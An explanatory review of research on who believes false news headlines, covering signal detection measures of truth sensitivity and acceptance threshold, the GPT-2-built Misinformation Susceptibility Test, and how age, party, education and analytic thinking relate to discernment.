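# Who believes false claims: the psychology of individual susceptibility to misinformation, and how well language models simulate it

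## What does susceptibility to misinformation mean, and how is it measured?

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person who spreads it intends to deceive. Susceptibility to misinformation is a person's tendency to judge such information true. People differ widely in this tendency, and psychologists have studied for about a decade which traits, thinking habits and political loyalties correlate with it. More recently, researchers have studied whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can stand in for particular people in surveys and reproduce the same patterns.

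Exposure alone does not explain who believes misinformation. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) cites a US survey in which 73% of respondents had encountered misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, yet by May 2023 fewer than 20% of Americans were unvaccinated. The survey did find lower vaccination among those who had encountered the false claims, but most of them evidently did not act on the claims. Vaccination is also only a rough measure of belief, since people get vaccinated for other reasons, such as to keep a job or to travel. Similarly, *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (Alabri, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which exposure to health misinformation had only a small average effect on false belief.

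Alabri's review also shows that researchers use the word "susceptibility" loosely. Some call a person susceptible if they judge a false claim to be accurate, others if the claim changes their attitudes or behaviour, and others if they pass it on. Most experiments on individual differences measure judgements of accuracy.

### The headline task

In the standard experiment, participants read a set of true and false news headlines and say whether each one is accurate. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) is a typical example. It used 15 false headlines about the pandemic that fact-checking sites or health experts had rejected, and 15 true ones from mainstream news outlets. Each appeared as a Facebook post with a picture and an opening sentence, and participants answered yes or no to whether, to the best of their knowledge, the claim was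 accurate. Other researchers drop the pictures or replace yes and no with a rating scale. Hubeny and colleagues related 15 measures of personality and thinking style to performance on the task. They used 80 plain-text headlines, 20 for each combination of true or false with pro-Democrat or pro-Republican.

The simplest score is the number of false headlines a person believed. A slightly better one, which many papers call discernment, is the share of true headlines the person believed minus the share of false ones. Someone who believed 9 of 15 true headlines and 3 of 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

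Researchers could instead ask people about themselves. On *The Online Misinformation Susceptibility Scale*, developed in Greece in 2025, respondents rate nine items from "always" to "never", and their answers are added up. This is quick, but people may be poor judges of their own skill. Alabri concludes from several studies that self-rated ability to handle online health information reflects confidence more than competence. The Greek scale's developers did check it against headlines, but used only four.

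### Truth sensitivity, acceptance threshold and myside bias

A person can believe a false headline because they cannot tell true from false, or because they believe most of what they read. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) traces the theory to the psychology of the senses. The theory treats true claims as the signal and false ones as noise. Calling a true headline true is a hit, and calling a false headline true is a false alarm. H is the share of true headlines a person accepts, and FA is the share of false headlines they accept.

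The theory assumes that every headline gives the reader some impression of plausibility. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two sets overlap, and each forms a bell curve. The reader calls "true" anything above some cut-off. Truth sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from H and FA:

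d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0; z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) about −0.52. A d′ of 0 means that the person accepts true and false headlines at the same rate. A c of 0 means that the person leans neither way, a positive c that they lean towards rejecting claims, and a negative c that they lean towards accepting them.

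Take two people, Ana and Ben, who each judge 20 true and 20 false headlines.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1.05 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 | 0.52 |

Both believe six falsehoods, so they would seem equally susceptible if we only counted the false claims they believe. But Ana is fairly good at telling true headlines from false ones, while Ben can't tell them apart and rejects most of both. If Ben accepted 14 of each kind instead, he would believe 14 falsehoods. His c would fall to −0.52, but his d′ would stay at 0 because he would be no better or worse at telling true from false.

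Myside bias is the habit of accepting claims that fit one's own views more readily than claims that do not. Researchers measure it as c for uncongenial headlines minus c for congenial ones. Suppose a Democrat accepts 70% of the true and 50% of the false pro-Democrat headlines, but 50% of the true and 30% of the false pro-Republican ones. Her d′ is 0.52 for both sets, so she tells true from false equally well in each. Her c is −0.26 for the congenial headlines and 0.26 for the uncongenial ones, so her myside bias is 0.52.

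The 274 Americans in Hubeny and colleagues' political study accepted an average of 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, with a mean d′ of 0.52, a mean c of 0.38 and a mean myside bias of 0.66. A different group accepted 66% of true statements about COVID-19 vaccines and 24% of false ones. Scores therefore depend a good deal on the claims used, and a person's d′ on one set of headlines is a poor guide to how well they would do in absolute terms on another.

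### Reading a correlation

Most findings about who is susceptible are reported as a correlation, r, between a trait and one of these scores. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two measures have no linear relationship. Its square is the explained variance, R², which is the share of the variation between people on one measure that the other accounts for. With several predictors, R² is the share they account for together.

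A common rule of thumb calls a correlation of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large, which correspond to 1%, 9% and 25% of the variance. If a trait and a test score were uncorrelated, about 50 of every 100 people in the upper half on the trait would also be in the upper half on the test. With bell-shaped scores, that number rises to about 53 at r = .10, 60 at r = .30 and 67 at r = .50. So a correlation of .30, which is considered respectable in this field, still leaves many exceptions, and a correlation of any size doesn't by itself show that the trait causes the belief.

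Noisy measurement also pulls correlations towards zero. Hubeny and colleagues' measure of the acceptance threshold had an internal consistency of .91, where 1 is perfect, but their measure of truth sensitivity reached only .68. A trait's correlation with truth sensitivity will therefore look somewhat weaker in such data than it really is.

### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

For years, most laboratories wrote or collected their own test headlines, so it was unclear whether two studies had measured the same thing. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) tried to provide a shared test in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*.

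They produced the false items with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it examples from five existing questionnaires, including scales of conspiracy belief and a scale of bullshit receptivity (the tendency to find randomly generated, grand-sounding sentences profound), and had it generate thousands of headlines. The true items came from outlets that a media-rating site classed as least biased and very high in factual reporting, such as Reuters, the Associated Press and the Pew Research Center. The resulting pool had 413 items. Four misinformation researchers from different countries sorted them into real and fake without seeing the answers, and the team kept the 289 that at least three of the four classified correctly. Experts then narrowed these to 100, and 409 Americans judged all of them.

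For the final cut, the team looked for items that sharply separated high scorers from low scorers and together covered a range of difficulty. They ended up with a 20-item test, half true and half false, and an 8-item short form. One of the false headlines is "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins", and one of the true ones is "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms by 2021".

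The test yields five scores. Veracity discernment is the total number of correct answers. Real news detection and fake news detection are the numbers of correct answers on the real and fake items. Distrust measures the tendency to call everything fake, and naivety the tendency to call everything real. In a sample of 3,479 American adults, matched to the population on age and gender, the average total was 14 out of 20, and half of the sample scored between 11 and 17. The British average was 13.

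One way to check whether the test measures susceptibility is to compare it with similar tests. Scores on the 20-item version correlated at .58 with scores on an older headline task about COVID-19, explaining 33% of the variance in that task. Conspiracy mentality, bullshit receptivity and the Cognitive Reflection Test (short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer) together explained 19%. The difference is less impressive than it sounds, because one headline test ought to predict another better than a personality scale does. The correlation was only .26 with another set of misinformation items, from an online game called Go Viral!. When people retook the test eight to nine months later, their scores correlated at .58 with their first ones. That fits a fairly stable trait that a single sitting measures with a lot of error.

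Maertens and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate the false items, starting from conspiracy questionnaires. Several items, such as the claim that the government spreads disease through the airwaves and food supply, are close to statements in those questionnaires, so some of the correlation between this test and conspiracy mentality may come from shared content. Two of the ten false items also disparage the left, and none disparages the right. The team found no item that worked differently for people of different ideologies, but the set still can't be used to calculate myside bias.

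The team gave the short form to 421 Americans before and after they played *Bad News*, a 15-minute online game that teaches common manipulation techniques. The separate scores showed that players got better at spotting fake news but worse at recognising real news, and that their distrust increased. Their total score did not change significantly. An evaluation with only false headlines would have recorded a clear success. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier reanalysis with a similar result, in which the apparent improvement in detection after training was a greater readiness to call anything false.

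### Believing a claim and sharing it

Sharing is a poor measure of susceptibility because people are sometimes willing to share claims they would not judge accurate. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 political headlines and randomly assigned each person to judge their accuracy or to say whether they would consider sharing them. Those who judged accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. Those who decided about sharing were willing to share true headlines only 5.9 points more often than false ones, but headlines that suited their party 19.3 points more often than those that did not.

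One false headline stated that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Among Republicans, 15.7% of those asked about its accuracy called it accurate, while 51.1% of those asked about sharing would have considered sharing it. Across all false headlines that favoured the participant's side, the figures were 18.2% and 37.4%. Different people answered the two questions, so the results do not show that any individual would share a headline they had just called false, but they do show that belief cannot account for all the sharing. The pattern also appeared outside politics. In the COVID-19 experiment from 2020, whether a claim was true affected accuracy judgements about five times as much as sharing intentions.

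To find out what else drives sharing, Pennycook and colleagues ran a further experiment with 710 Americans, some of whom had to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. They estimated that 51% of the willingness to share false headlines came from inattention, meaning that people would not have shared the headlines if they had considered accuracy. Another 33% came from people who mistook the headlines for true, and 16% from people willing to share headlines they thought were false. These percentages are specific to that sample and set of headlines, and the confidence intervals are wide (38% to 62% for inattention).

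Belief still matters to sharing. A 2026 study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, found that participants were more willing to share debunked claims they had misjudged. But they judged each claim before saying whether they would share it, and the order of questions changes the answers. Ziv Epstein, a co-author of the 2021 paper, told MIT News that when researchers ask about sharing and accuracy together, "it can undermine people's capacity for truth discernment". Putting the two questions to separate groups avoids this problem, but it limits research on individuals because nobody has both scores.

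### How well people do on average

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, with a Cohen's d of 1.12, meaning that the average ratings were 1.12 standard deviations apart. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for true news is higher than about 87% of the ratings for false news. True news was rated as more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons.

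Pfänder and Altay also asked which kind of mistake people make more. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who rates true headlines at 0.6 on average and false ones at 0.3 is off by 0.4 on the true ones and 0.3 on the false ones, and so errs towards scepticism. Participants overall did too, but this tendency was much smaller (d = 0.32) and far less consistent than their tendency to rate true news above false news, appearing in 203 of the 303 comparisons. In the studies with individual answers available, 80% of people rated true news above false news and 59% leaned towards scepticism. The 20% who did not rate true news higher must include some who were merely unlucky, since a typical participant sees only about 20 headlines.

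The excess scepticism is the less certain of the two results. Sultan and colleagues pooled 256,337 individual judgements from 31 American experiments and found an overall accuracy of 68%, with almost no bias towards calling headlines true or false. People correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. The answer format may explain part of the disagreement. Pfänder and Altay measured excess scepticism at 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale and about 0.22 in studies with a yes-or-no question, so some of what they measured is probably reluctance to give true news the top rating.

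### Limits of the method

The selection of headlines is a larger problem. Nearly all the false items in Pfänder and Altay's collection had been checked by fact-checking sites, which do not pick claims at random. Three papers instead took headlines from news outlets in real time and had both participants and fact-checkers rate them soon after publication. In those studies, participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and they were too credulous rather than too suspicious. Whether the public appears gullible or too suspicious therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the headlines. Comparisons between people who judged the same headlines are more reliable, though a list with more of one side's falsehoods can still distort them.

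The usual half-and-half mix of true and false headlines also differs from ordinary life, where true news greatly outnumbers false. This changes how many errors of each kind a given threshold produces. Suppose 5 in every 100 headlines a person meets are false, and the person behaves like the average participant in Hubeny and colleagues' political study. They would wrongly accept one or two false headlines and wrongly reject about 51 true ones. People would probably trust more if they expected fewer false headlines, which is one reason not to treat a laboratory value of c as a fixed property of the person. Asking people about accuracy also makes them attend to it, and a person scrolling through a feed gets no such prompt.

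Almost all of these studies recruit participants online. In Pfänder and Altay's analysis, 88% of participants came from the United States and Europe, 6% from Asia and 2% from Africa. The source of volunteers also matters within a country. When Maertens and colleagues compared their samples, the structure of the test varied more between recruitment platforms than between Britain and the United States.

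Headlines also become outdated. Maertens and colleagues found that their test worked about as well in August 2022 as in 2020, but they expect it to need new items from time to time, as intelligence tests do. For example, respondents in 2020 had to judge whether the company's plan in the hotel headline sounded plausible, while respondents today have to remember whether a hotel chain announced such a plan years ago.

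## Do age, education and political affiliation predict who is fooled?

Age and party predict how well Americans tell true headlines from false ones, but education hardly does. The best evidence comes from Sultan and colleagues, who pooled the raw answers of 11,561 people in 31 American experiments instead of averaging published results. This let them fit one signal detection model to everyone and estimate how eight factors relate to truth sensitivity and to the acceptance threshold. Four factors were demographic (age, gender, education and party). The others were analytic thinking, whether a headline suited the participant's party, the interaction of those two, and whether the participant recognised the headline.

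### Eight predictors in 31 experiments

The average d′ was 1.19. For age, education, analytic thinking and party fit, each estimate below compares one standard deviation above the average with one below. For age, that means comparing roughly a 57-year-old with a 26-year-old. The gender, party and familiarity estimates compare two groups. Sultan and colleagues scored bias in the opposite direction to c, so the last column reverses their signs, and a positive number there means a stricter threshold. Brackets show 95% credible intervals.

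| Comparison | Change in d′ | Change in c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older v. younger | +0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | +0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) |
| Women v. men | +0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) |
| More v. less educated | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | −0.10 (−0.14 to −0.05) |
| Republicans v. Democrats | −0.42 (−0.51 to −0.32) | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.06) |
| High v. low CRT score | +0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | +0.19 (0.12 to 0.26) |
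| Headline suits v. opposes own party | +0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | −0.29 (−0.37 to −0.22) |
| Extra effect of party fit at high v. low CRT score | +0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | −0.16 (−0.24 to −0.09) |
| Familiar v. unfamiliar headline | +0.16 (−0.03 to 0.30) | −1.03 (−1.34 to −0.67) |

Only analytic thinking, party and age are clearly associated with truth sensitivity (d′). Younger people have a d′ of 1.00 and older people 1.38, which would give 69% and 75% correct answers with a neutral threshold. The party gap is about as large. For analytic thinking, the same calculation gives 67% for low CRT scorers and 78% for high scorers. Older people and high CRT scorers also have stricter thresholds for judging a headline true, so their advantage is mainly on false headlines.

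People are more willing to accept a headline as true when it fits their party or is familiar, but neither factor clearly changes how well they tell true headlines from false ones. Familiarity has a very large effect. A reader with an average ability to tell them apart who accepts 13% of false headlines and 53% of true ones when they are unfamiliar would accept about 47% and 87% when they are familiar. But only six of the experiments asked about familiarity, and they relied on people's own reports, so some participants may have said they recognised a headline because it sounded plausible.

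The null result for education is uncertain because its interval only just reaches zero and the analysis may have understated the effect. Sultan and colleagues had to reduce education to three levels, and they used the average for the four experiments that had not recorded it. Their model also holds CRT scores constant. If schooling improves analytic thinking, or if analytic people stay in school longer, that part of the graduates' advantage appears in the CRT row. So schooling adds little among people with the same CRT score, age and party, but graduates as a group may still do better. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Educated but easily fooled*, overstates the finding by describing highly educated people as just as likely to fall for misinformation.

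Where researchers recruited participants mattered more than the participants' age or party. People from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 0.60 higher on d′ than people from Lucid, a supplier of survey respondents. Showing the source of each headline raised d′ by 0.44.

### Why do older Americans share more false news?

Older people may be better at spotting false headlines, but Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) found in *Less than you think* that they shared more false news than younger people did. They linked 1,191 survey respondents to their Facebook posts from the 2016 US election campaign and counted links to 21 websites known for fabricated news. More than 90% of respondents shared none. Respondents over 65 shared an average of 0.75 articles from these sites, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group. After adjusting for ideology, education and the number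 of links people posted, Guess and colleagues estimated that the over-65s shared nearly seven times as many as the under-30s.

Later papers often cite that figure, but it is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 29, and a different list of websites gave an estimate between three and four. The finding that older users shared more false news is better supported than the size of the difference. Age did not predict the sharing of ordinary news, so older users were not just posting more of everything.

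"Older" also covers different ages in the two studies. The oldest third of Sultan and colleagues' participants starts at age 48, while the Facebook result depends on people over 65.

Another possible reason for the conflict is that older people who join online panels have better digital skills than others their age, which Sultan and colleagues acknowledge. Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024) could check this in *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news*, because nearly 10,000 Americans rated headlines in 2018 and about 4,500 of them also let the researchers track their web browsing. The over-60s made about half a visit more to dubious news sites than the under-30s, but were no worse at telling false headlines from mainstream ones. Differences between samples are therefore unlikely to explain the conflict.

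They may explain some of the older adults' advantage, though, because it disappeared in this more representative sample. Older participants rated both false and mainstream headlines as less accurate, so they were more skeptical overall but no better at telling them apart. The statistical adjustments could also explain why the advantage disappeared. Lyons and colleagues held political knowledge constant, which would remove the advantage if older people do better because they know more about politics.

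**Digital skill.** Many researchers blame a lack of experience online. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* (2022) argues that older people have weaker internet skills on average and less practice with online platforms. Lyons and colleagues reasoned that if this were the main problem, training should help older people most. In one of their surveys, a random half of the participants received ten tips for spotting false news, such as looking closely at the web address. The tips improved discernment overall, but helped the over-60s no more than the under-30s.

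That test is weak because the surveys did not measure digital skill directly, and the interval around the age difference is wide enough to include one as large as the tips' average effect. The older participants' good headline scores are better evidence against the skill explanation, but a survey question about a headline does not test whether someone can spot a paid advertisement or an imitation news site in a crowded feed.

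**Exposure.** Guess and colleagues saw what people posted but not what appeared in their feeds, so older users may have met more false articles. In Lyons and colleagues' tracking data, the over-60s made about 14 more visits to mainstream news sites than the under-30s, but dubious sites also made up a larger share of their news visits, so the amount of news they read is only part of the explanation. Repetition may also contribute. *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* (Lyons, 2023) found that earlier exposure affects older people's judgements more than younger people's, but concluded from the size of the effect that other factors may matter more.

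**Political interest and partisanship** is the explanation with the most evidence. In the 2018 surveys, older people were more interested in politics and more often identified strongly with a party. Participants also rated how warmly they felt towards each party out of 100, and the gap between their own party and the other was about 11 points wider among over-60s than under-30s.

Older participants' headline ratings were also more partisan. On a four-point accuracy scale, under-30s rated false headlines 0.48 points higher when the headlines suited their party, and over-60s rated them 0.63 points higher. The age difference was larger for hyperpartisan headlines, which are heavily slanted but not rated false by fact-checkers. Under-30s again rated those that suited their party 0.48 points higher, but over-60s rated them 0.86 points higher. Older participants were also worse at telling hyperpartisan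 headlines from mainstream ones.

Experiments and tracking studies may therefore conflict partly because they use different material. Experiments usually test claims that fact-checkers have rejected, while tracking studies often count every visit to a list of websites that mix false stories with slanted ones. This difference explains less of the Facebook result, because Guess and colleagues removed hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart from their list. They still counted every article from the remaining sites, whether or not it was false.

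Browsing data on health also suggest that politics matters. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons, King and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,059 Americans for four weeks. Only 13% visited any low-credibility health site, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*. Older adults, especially those on the right, made a disproportionate share of the visits, but Lyons called the age effect "way bigger for politics" than for health. He suggested that people get no feeling of team identity from sharing health misinformation.

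**Motives for sharing.** Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, tested whether older people share more misinformation because they can't recognise it or because they prefer news that suits their side. They showed political headlines to about 1,700 Americans and 700 Brazilians and asked how likely they would be to share each one. In a follow-up experiment, they also asked whether the claims were true. CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025) reports that older participants were no worse at telling true from false. In both countries and across parties, they were more partisan in what they believed and what they would share. The results fit the explanation that people need less convincing when news suits their side, so they believe such claims too easily and then share them. Van Boven and Ramos did not conclude that older people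 knowingly share falsehoods.

In a 2026 talk, whose abstract the Social Science Research Council published, Lyons also suggested a social reason: older people have smaller and more like-minded social networks, which reward them for sharing partisan news. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for partisanship itself.

### The party gap and the supply of false claims

The difference between Republicans and Democrats is harder to interpret than the age difference, because false political claims in the United States do not favour both parties equally. An unbalanced set of headlines can create a gap between equally able people. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each accept 70% of true and 50% of false headlines that favour their own party, and 50% of true and 30% of false headlines that favour the other party. On a balanced test they score the same. But if all the false headlines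 favour Republicans and all the true ones favour Democrats, the Democrat accepts 70% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones, for a d′ of 1.05. The Republican accepts 50% of each, for a d′ of 0.

Real headlines are less lopsided, but Sultan and colleagues cite research showing that misinformation still tends to favour conservative positions and true news liberal ones. In the Facebook study, for example, most of the 21 websites were pro-Trump. At least one article from the 21 sites was shared by 18.1% of Republicans (only 38 people) and 3.5% of Democrats (only 17). Guess and colleagues warned that conservatives might be no more inclined than liberals to share false news once they come across it.

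An imbalance like the one in the example should not by itself produce the gap in the pooled experiments, because Sultan and colleagues adjusted for whether each headline suited the participant's party. They used the language model GPT-4 to classify the headlines' political leaning, and its answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of the headlines they had already classified.

But pro-Republican and pro-Democrat headlines can also differ in how hard they are to judge. If the pro-Republican falsehoods that fact-checkers pick are more plausible than the pro-Democrat ones, Republicans face a harder test. Democrats may also have seen more of the true headlines before, since these usually come from mainstream outlets. Showing the source of a headline raised d′ by 0.17 more for Republicans than for Democrats, so some of the gap depends on what information people get. The analysis also left out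 independents, who shared about as many false articles as Republicans did in the Facebook study.

The right sample of claims depends on the question. To find out which party's supporters hold more false beliefs, researchers should test claims in proportion to how widely they circulate, and Republicans will then probably do worse. To compare the two sides' ability to tell true claims from false ones, researchers need claims that are equally plausible and familiar to both, which is much harder to arrange.

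### Which patterns hold outside the United States?

The largest multi-country dataset comes from a website where anyone could take the 20-item Misinformation Susceptibility Test. In *Profiling misinformation susceptibility*, Kyrychenko, Koo and colleagues analysed the results of 66,242 people in 24 countries. Dolan (2025) reports in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds* that the main patterns generally remained when the researchers excluded Americans.

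Older people again scored higher. In ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News*, Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, averaged 16.4 correct answers out of 20, while the three older generations averaged between 17.6 and 17.9. The gap may be larger in the general population. The University of Cambridge reported that in a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,516 American adults, 36% of people aged 65 or over scored above 16, compared with only 11% of those under 30. Both studies compared people of different ages at one time, so they can't show whether today's young people will improve as they get older.

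*Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, based on surveys from 2020, shows that older people were less susceptible in Ireland, Spain, Britain and the United States, but slightly more susceptible in Mexico.

People on the right usually do worse, but the gap varies. On the public website, average scores fell from 17.9 among the extremely liberal to 15.4 among the extremely conservative. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* (Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) also found that people on the right did worse, in a representative sample of 3,025 Italians. In the COVID-19 surveys, right-wing views were associated with greater susceptibility in Ireland, Mexico and Spain, but the British and American estimates were too close to zero to establish a direction. The choice of claims also matters, because the website's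 test includes false items against the left but none against the right.

The results for education are the least consistent. On the website, people with a high school education or less scored 16.4 on average, and those with a graduate degree scored 17.9. In the COVID-19 surveys, education made almost no difference in any of the five countries. Gender differences are small and vary in direction between studies. Women scored 0.4 points below men on the website, but were less susceptible than men in the Spanish and American COVID-19 surveys.

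The website's sample is large but not representative. About 79% of participants called themselves liberal to some degree, and only 245 called themselves extremely conservative. The test was available only in English, so the ranking of countries, with Finland first and China last, is close to meaningless. Average scores were also well above the 14 out of 20 that Maertens and colleagues found in their American sample, so the website evidently attracted people who are good at the test.

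Older people may not share more fake news everywhere either. Arin, Mazrekaj and Thum surveyed people in Germany and Britain for *Ability of detecting and willingness to share fake news* (2023) and separated accidental from deliberate sharing. Accidental sharing was much more common than deliberate sharing and decreased with age. In Britain, deliberate sharing was more common among younger people. The contrast with the United States may come partly from the method, because Arin and colleagues relied on surveys while Guess and colleagues recorded what people posted.

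## Does analytic thinking protect people from false claims?

People who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are better than others at telling true headlines from false ones. In the 31 American experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, CRT scores were more strongly linked to this ability than age, education or political party. The usual explanation is that high scorers stop to think before they believe a claim. But they may also be more intelligent, better informed or more careful when taking surveys.

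### The bat-and-ball problem

According to dual-process theory, people think in two ways. Intuition gives a quick answer without effort. Deliberation is slower and takes effort, but it can correct wrong intuitions. People tend to avoid that effort, so many wrong intuitions go uncorrected.

The CRT consists of puzzles that tempt people into this kind of error. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Although the arithmetic is easy, *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) cites an experiment in which 65% of participants answered 10 cents.

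Some versions of the test need no arithmetic. One puzzle, for example, asks what position a runner holds after overtaking whoever was second. The tempting answer is first, but the right answer is second.

The same idea may apply to news. A false headline may seem right at first because it is familiar or favours the reader's side, but a reader who stops to think may find reasons to doubt it. If so, reflective people should be better at judging headlines, whichever side the headlines favour. Other researchers, notably the legal scholar Dan Kahan, argue instead that in politics people use their reasoning to defend what their side believes, so good reasoners should be especially ready to accept falsehoods that suit their side.

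### Reflective people and partisan headlines

Pennycook and Rand tested these two predictions against each other. In January 2017 they showed 802 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines. A third of the headlines favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans, and a third were not political, including a false story that Iceland was paying immigrants $5,000 a month to marry Icelandic women. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale and then solved seven CRT puzzles, four of them without numbers. That summer, another 2,644 people judged 24 political headlines. Both samples came from Mechanical Turk.

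The table shows how CRT scores correlate with people's accuracy ratings of false headlines and with their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

| Participants and headlines | Belief in false headlines, first sample | Discernment, first sample | Belief in false headlines, second sample | Discernment, second sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton supporters, pro-Democrat | −.25 | .28 | −.20 | .23 |
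| Clinton supporters, pro-Republican | −.16 | .10 | −.21 | .19 |
| Trump supporters, pro-Republican | −.08 | .20 | −.14 | .15 |
| Trump supporters, pro-Democrat | −.12 | .23 | −.17 | .15 |

Belief in politically congenial false headlines fell as CRT scores rose among supporters of both candidates, whereas Kahan's account predicts that it would rise. The correlation for Trump supporters in the first sample, −.08, is too small to distinguish from zero. High scorers showed better discernment in every row. Across all headlines, discernment correlated with CRT scores at .27 in the first sample and .22 in the second. Both correlations dropped only slightly when Pennycook and Rand adjusted for age, gender, education and conservatism. Most of the advantage came from doubting false headlines, as CRT scores correlated more weakly and less consistently with belief in true ones.

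Pennycook and Rand also calculated the correlation between CRT scores and perceived accuracy for each of 44 political headlines, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters. A different group had already rated how likely each headline was to be true. High scorers were more sceptical than low scorers of the headlines this group found implausible, and more willing to believe those it found plausible. Plausibility strongly predicted the correlations (r = .80 among Clinton supporters and .82 among Trump supporters), but the headlines' political slant did not clearly predict them.

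People who fabricate stories to attract attention often make them far-fetched, so plausibility is a good guide to whether that kind of news is true. But reflective readers might do no better than anyone else on false claims that sound reasonable or true ones that sound absurd, because plausibility is misleading in those cases. There is also less evidence about plausible headlines, because the set contained few that people found very likely.

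The review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* cites a replication of the main result with 1,973 participants and a study that reached the opposite conclusion. The "not biased" part of Pennycook and Rand's title is more open to dispute than the "lazy" part. According to two reanalyses of their data cited in *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, Pennycook and Rand underestimated the influence of partisanship. Truth sensitivity and myside bias are scored separately, so someone can be good at telling true headlines from false ones and still judge headlines that favor their own side more leniently.

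### The same link in 16 countries

All of those participants were American. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, recruited 34,286 social media users, about 2,000 in each country, in early 2021. They used 45 headlines about COVID-19 because people everywhere faced some of the same false claims about the pandemic. Each participant saw ten true and ten false headlines. About a quarter of the participants (8,527) rated the headlines' accuracy, and the others said whether they would share them. Everyone then answered three CRT puzzles.

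Higher CRT scores were associated with better discernment in all 16 countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false headlines was 3.4 points wider for each standard deviation on the CRT, after adjusting for age, sex, education and socio-economic status. A college degree was also associated with better discernment, but only about half as strongly.

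The association is more impressive for its consistency than for its size. Participants in India rated the false headlines as more than twice as accurate as participants in Britain did, and an association of 3.4 points per standard deviation could hardly explain that difference. Arechar and colleagues also found that measures of cognitive sophistication were more closely tied to discernment in countries with less corruption and a less collectivist culture. They matched each sample to the country's age and sex mix, but the participants were online volunteers who in some countries were much better educated than the population.

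### What happens when people have no time to think?

None of this shows that thinking itself protects people from false claims. To test that, researchers have to change how much people think and see whether their answers change. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had about 600 Americans judge 16 political headlines twice each. The first time, participants had seven seconds to say whether the headline was accurate, while also remembering a pattern of five dots on a four-by-four grid. The memory task was meant to use up the attention that deliberation requires. Then they saw the headline again, with no dots to remember and no time limit. About 400 others gave a single, unhurried answer to each headline.

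Participants believed fewer false headlines after they had time to reconsider, and about as many true ones as before. The reported coefficients suggest that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third, so someone who at first accepted 25% of false headlines would accept about 19% after reflection. The improvement was similar whether or not a headline favored the participant's party, and there was no sign that reflection made people more or less partisan.

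The group that answered only once helps rule out the possibility that people revised their answers merely because they were asked twice. That group also believed fewer false headlines than the other group did in its hurried first answers. On headlines that opposed their party, people who answered once did slightly better than those giving a second answer. Bago and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that people partly stick to what they said first. If so, comparing first and second answers somewhat understates how much deliberation can help. Few participants believed the false headlines at all, so the sample may have missed the people who are most easily fooled.

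*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) tested a time limit without the memory task. In the study, 760 American Democrats and Republicans each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. Half had six seconds per headline, and the rest had no limit. Everyone earned five pence for each correct answer, but those with a time limit lost the payment if they ran over it.

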